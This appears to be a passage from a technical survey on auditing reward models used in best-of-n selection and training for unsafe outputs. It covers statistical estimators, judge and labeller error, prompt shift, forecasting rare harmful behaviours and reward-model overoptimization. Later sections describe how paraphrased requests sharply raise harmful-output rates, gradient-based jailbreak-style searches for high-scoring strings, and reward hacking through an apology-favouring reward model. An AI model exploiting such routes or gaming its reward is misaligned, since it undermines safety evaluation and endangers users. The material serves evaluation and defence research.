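A judge with the same blind spots as the reward model is therefore almost no help, but it does little harm if people label a random sample of winners. A good judge can save people a lot of labelling here, but it saves little when failures are much rarer. At a true rate of 0.1%, unlimited automatic labels from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would reduce the variance by only about 7%.

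The human labels have to come from winners chosen by the same reward model at the same budget. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator, unlike prediction-powered inference, still works if the unsafe rate differs between the calibration set and the test set. However, the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets, and selection can change them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a maximum-likelihood method with limits on the judge's error rates, but those limits would have to hold for winners too.

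### When the same scores select and evaluate

Some systems use a chat model's scores both to choose the best output and to report how good it is. If the scores vary from one call to the next, the chosen output's score is too high on average, because an output is more likely to be chosen when its score happens to be high. For example, suppose two equally good outputs each pass a safety check half the time. At least one of them passes 75% of the time, so the chosen output has a passing result 75% of the time, although it would pass a new check only 50% of the time.

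Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, describe when one can remove this bias without new scores. They assume that each output has k independent scores and that the system selects the output with the highest average over j scores. With k = 3 and j = 2, their method selects a winner using the first two scores and evaluates it with the third. It then rotates the roles of the three scores and averages the results. Each winner is evaluated with a score that wasn't used to select it, so the estimate of the winner's average score is unbiased.

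An unbiased estimator exists only if j is less than k, for the same reason that too few comparisons can't give an unbiased estimate of V^(n−1). With yes-or-no scores, the quantity to estimate is a polynomial of degree j + 1 in each output's pass probability, because selecting the winner with j scores contributes degree j and the winner's own pass probability contributes one more. Estimating this polynomial without bias takes at least j + 1 scores per output.

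Removing the bias can increase the mean squared error when j = k − 1, which leaves only one score for evaluation. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², the worst-case mean squared error of the best unbiased estimator shrinks in proportion to σ²/√k, compared with σ²/k if some bias is acceptable. With two equally good outputs, the holdout method's mean squared error is 1.9 times that of taking the higher average at k = 16, and 3.2 times at k = 100. But in a simulation with eight equally good outputs, a budget of four and k = 16, the holdout method had the lower error, 0.045 compared with 0.080 for the biased method.

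The system can avoid the problem by using all k scores to select the winner and then scoring that output once more. The selection doesn't depend on the new score, so on average that score equals the winner's true mean score. The impossibility result doesn't apply, because it covers only estimates from the original scores.

Both methods require independent scores. In another of Shah and Li's simulations, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, a correlation of 0.1 between repeated scores of the same output produced a bias of 0.04. They tested the method only on synthetic scores. A reward model that always gives an output the same score can't provide a new one, and a judge that always misses a certain kind of harm won't catch it by scoring the output again. A new score removes the effect of chance, but finding an error that the scores share takes a human label or a judge with different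 weaknesses.

### When people disagree

The formula for the reported rate also applies to human labellers, so a person who wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs turns a true rate of 0.1% into about 1.1%. Dobi and colleagues check their automated labels against the majority vote of three people. If each of the three wrongly flagged 1% of safe outputs, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would wrongly flag only about 0.03%.

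On borderline outputs, however, people may disagree because they define "unsafe" differently. Dobi and colleagues report that their automated judge's false positives are usually borderline and rarely harmless. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. A majority vote would settle them, but it hides how much the estimate depends on the definition of unsafe.

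An auditor can instead report the rate under several definitions of "harmful". *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counts everything from 3 (partial compliance) upwards as harmful. Its labellers rated whether the model complied, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count. Suppose people rated 3,000 winners on this scale and gave nine of them a 3, three a 4 and none a 5. The harmful share would be 0.4% if the auditor counted scores of 3 and above, and 0.1% if the auditor counted only 4 and above.

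| Definition of unsafe | Unsafe winners | Estimated A_n | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 12 | 0.40% | 0.21% to 0.70% |
| 4 or higher | 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 5 only | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.12% |

The auditor should choose the main definition before seeing the results, because they might otherwise be tempted to report only the last row. If several people label each winner, the auditor can also record the fraction who called it unsafe, so that one unsafe vote out of three becomes a label of 1/3. The average of these labels estimates how often a randomly chosen labeller would call the returned output unsafe. The pool estimator works with these fractions without changing its weights.

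## When does a good estimate fail to carry over to deployment or training?

Even with perfect labels, an estimate describes only the prompts and generator used in the test. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it can still be wrong if users send different prompts, if the developer trains the generator on the reward model's scores, or if someone deliberately searches for unsafe outputs that score highly.

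### When the prompts change

Suppose best-of-64 returns an unsafe output half the time on one prompt in 10,000, and never on the others. The average unsafe selection rate, A_64, is then 0.005%. An audit with one run on each of 3,000 random prompts has an 86% chance of finding no failures, in which case its 95% upper bound would be 0.1%, which is correct. If the risky prompts later grow to 1% of requests, the average rises to 0.5%, five times the bound, although neither the reward model nor the generator has changed. An audit with three million of the old prompts would have measured the old average very precisely but would not have predicted the rise.

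Even rewording a request can keep an estimate from carrying over. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimator to compare 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings of each. Another language model, Grok-3, wrote the rewordings as plain paraphrases, not jailbreak attempts. The table gives the estimated probability of a harmful output when the request asks for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

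| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling supports the overall finding. For 100 of the requests, the team drew 100 outputs with the original wording and 100 with the most harmful rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. Some rewordings softened the request, which may explain part of the rise. For example, a question about beating up a neighbour without getting caught became one about confronting him and avoiding detection.

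These are base unsafe rates, so they don't measure how the reward model would rank the outputs. For Phi-4's original wording, the cap n·p keeps A_64 below 0.006% however the reward model ranks them. The cap is too loose to be useful after the rewording, so safety then depends entirely on the reward model. A test with the original wording would have contained almost no unsafe outputs for the reward model to rank.

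### Forecasting the worst prompt

A deployed model may receive billions of requests, so some prompts will be too rare to appear in any test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst of these will be. They start by estimating the base unsafe rate p for each test prompt. This is more informative than labelling each prompt safe or unsafe, because a prompt with p = 0.1% is a warning even if its first hundred outputs are all safe.

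The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of such a score follow one of three patterns. The team assumes the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line for high ψ:

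ln(share of prompts above ψ) = a·ψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of D prompts, they set the share to 1/D, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) for the worst of 100,000.

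The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests per substance. For each of four Claude models, the team used 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

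The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, because researchers can calculate that from a language model without generating any text. The same information worded differently didn't count. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team drew 100 to 500 outputs per request and counted any that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but in absolute terms it was 17 percentage points. The worst prompts therefore had high values of p, and an error in a large probability can't span many orders of magnitude.

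The method can forecast results only for more prompts of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The forecast also depends heavily on which prompts are in the test, because it uses only ten of them.

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their estimates of the probability of any harmful output. They then calculate the probability that at least one of D new prompts has a p above some threshold τ:

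1 − (share of test prompts with p ≤ τ)^D

The team pooled the 7,725 rewordings, used 30% of them to estimate the share, and predicted the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close at several thresholds. However, a random split puts versions of practically every request in both parts, so this tested the predictions only on new wordings of the same requests. The formula also gives zero for any threshold above the highest p in the test, so unlike Jones and colleagues' straight line, it can't predict a prompt worse than those already seen. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the straight-line method, but they didn't try it. An auditor could also forecast A_n instead of p, but would need a pool of outputs for every test prompt.

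### When the generator changes

Best-of-n stays fairly close to the generator, since it makes no output more than n times as probable. The usual measure of the overall distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output that best-of-n returns, we take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under best-of-n than under the generator, and then average. Without ties, that factor is the familiar weight n·u^(n−1). The average of ln u over the selected outputs is −1/n, so the divergence is:

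ln n + (n−1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n−1)/n

At n = 64 this is about 3.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to a typical 24-fold increase in probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that this widely used formula is an upper limit. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

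Reinforcement learning has no such cap, because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced. Suppose a generator writes a certain kind of unsafe output once in ten million draws on some prompt, and the reward model gives it the top score. Best-of-64 returns it at most 0.00064% of the time, and 30,000 test runs on that prompt would probably never produce it. But if training doubles the output's probability 23 times, it becomes the usual reply. Training can reinforce only the outputs it samples, so it may never find one this rare, but it can also reach it gradually by first favouring more common outputs that resemble it.

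Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward, but this can be a weak limit on how far training shifts the model toward high-scoring outputs. With a penalty weight of β, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each output a probability proportional to g(y)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where g(y) is its original probability. At β = 0.05, a value that Malik and colleagues used, scoring one point higher than another output multiplies an output's odds against it by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Training normally stops well short of that policy.

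The classic study of what happens as this pressure increases is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected or trained outputs with the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, with best-of-n as well as with reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

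- best-of-n: d·(k₁ − k₂·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(k₁ − k₂·ln d)

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The team chose the best-of-n formula using budgets up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Extrapolating from one method to the other is harder. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same rise or fall in the gold score, so a safe result for best-of-n at 3 nats doesn't show that training to 3 nats is safe. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the smaller reward model, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. These experiments used GPT-3 models and measured general quality, not safety.

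A reward model that does well on a benchmark can still give poor results when used for training. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models, using the common reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The chatbot's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores as far apart as 49.8 and 68.5 raised that average to similar levels, around the 60.3 of a version trained directly on preference data. But some with top benchmark scores barely helped, because they came from a different base model than the chatbot. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those in the PPO run. Best-of-n results still followed the benchmark scores, so someone choosing a reward model by a best-of-n test could have chosen a poor one for training.

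*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, reports that its ranking of reward models correlates only weakly with their ranking in best-of-n (0.26) and after PPO (0.37). The published correlations are all values that a comparison of six models can produce, so there may have been only six. In that case, correlations of this size could easily be chance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak link between accuracy and results after training, and similarly accurate reward models led to different outcomes.

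None of these results compares the unsafe selection rate before training with the unsafe rate afterwards. The closest evidence is the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which the judge that made more ranking errors produced the safer chatbot. This is the opposite of the usual worry, but it is another case where ranking errors poorly predicted the outcome of training.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Many refusals contain an apology, so such a model might pass a safety test by ranking refusals above compliance for the wrong reason. Training could then favour outputs that apologize and comply anyway, which the original generator may hardly ever write.

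After training, the auditor has to draw fresh outputs from the model, because it is a new generator and may produce outputs that the old pool doesn't contain.

### When someone searches for high scores

Random sampling mostly shows how a reward model scores ordinary text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead used ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and each model's vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. In comparison, the most probable answers from trained language models were mostly common words such as "The" and "A".

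The full rankings contained patterns that a benchmark average doesn't show. Two reward models from the same developer gave their lowest scores to very different answers, one mostly to violent words and slurs and the other mostly to fragments of code. Both models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, perhaps because these words appear often in the rejected outputs of safety data. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and some answers scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst.

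Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people's rankings of more than 7,000 things and ideas, taken from a website where visitors choose between pairs. The models agreed with people less on the 100 items that people ranked lowest (rank correlation 0.08) than on the 100 that people ranked highest (0.19). Most of the models placed the Holocaust, which people ranked last, substantially higher. Such an error affects best-of-n only if it lifts a bad output close to the top.

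Scoring every longer answer is impossible, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 17 quadrillion three-token answers. The team therefore adapted a search method designed to find jailbreaks. It starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly uses the reward model's gradients to suggest token swaps that would raise the score. For one small reward model, the search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, while the best single token scored 4.6. Many of the longer answers were ungrammatical, and one included "This famous response WINS!" The results show that very high scores can lie outside the fluent text that a generator normally produces. The typos and format changes in Reward Auditor stay much closer to ordinary text. The search results don't show unsafe outputs beating safe ones, because the strings it found were odd rather than dangerous.

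One defence is to lower the reward for unusual responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block train a second model on typical responses, use its prediction error as a sign that a response is atypical, and lower the reward in proportion to that error. They report that this substantially reduces the harm from large budgets in best-of-n. It would probably help less with an unsafe output that reads like a typical good answer, such as the polite advice on using a partner's saved password. The adjustment also changes the ranking, so estimates of θ and A_n made with the original scores no longer apply.

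A successful search proves that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs. Jones and colleagues point out that optimization can find cases too rare to come up in practice. If the generator gives each token of a 20-token string a probability of one in 1,000, the whole string has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and best-of-64 will almost never return it. That probability is only a lower limit for that kind of failure, because many similar strings may also score highly. The string can still serve as a starting point for an importance-sampling proposal.

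A search that finds no failures is weak evidence too, because it may have covered the wrong place or got stuck at a string that no single swap could improve. Unlike 3,000 random runs without a failure, it gives no upper bound on the failure rate.

The frequency of harmful outputs among ordinary users is also a poor guide to the frequency for an attacker, who can try many prompts and keep the one that works. By trying the 25 rewordings of the question about xenophobic attitudes on Phi-4, an attacker could go from a wording that produces a harmful output about once in a million draws to one that does so once in five.
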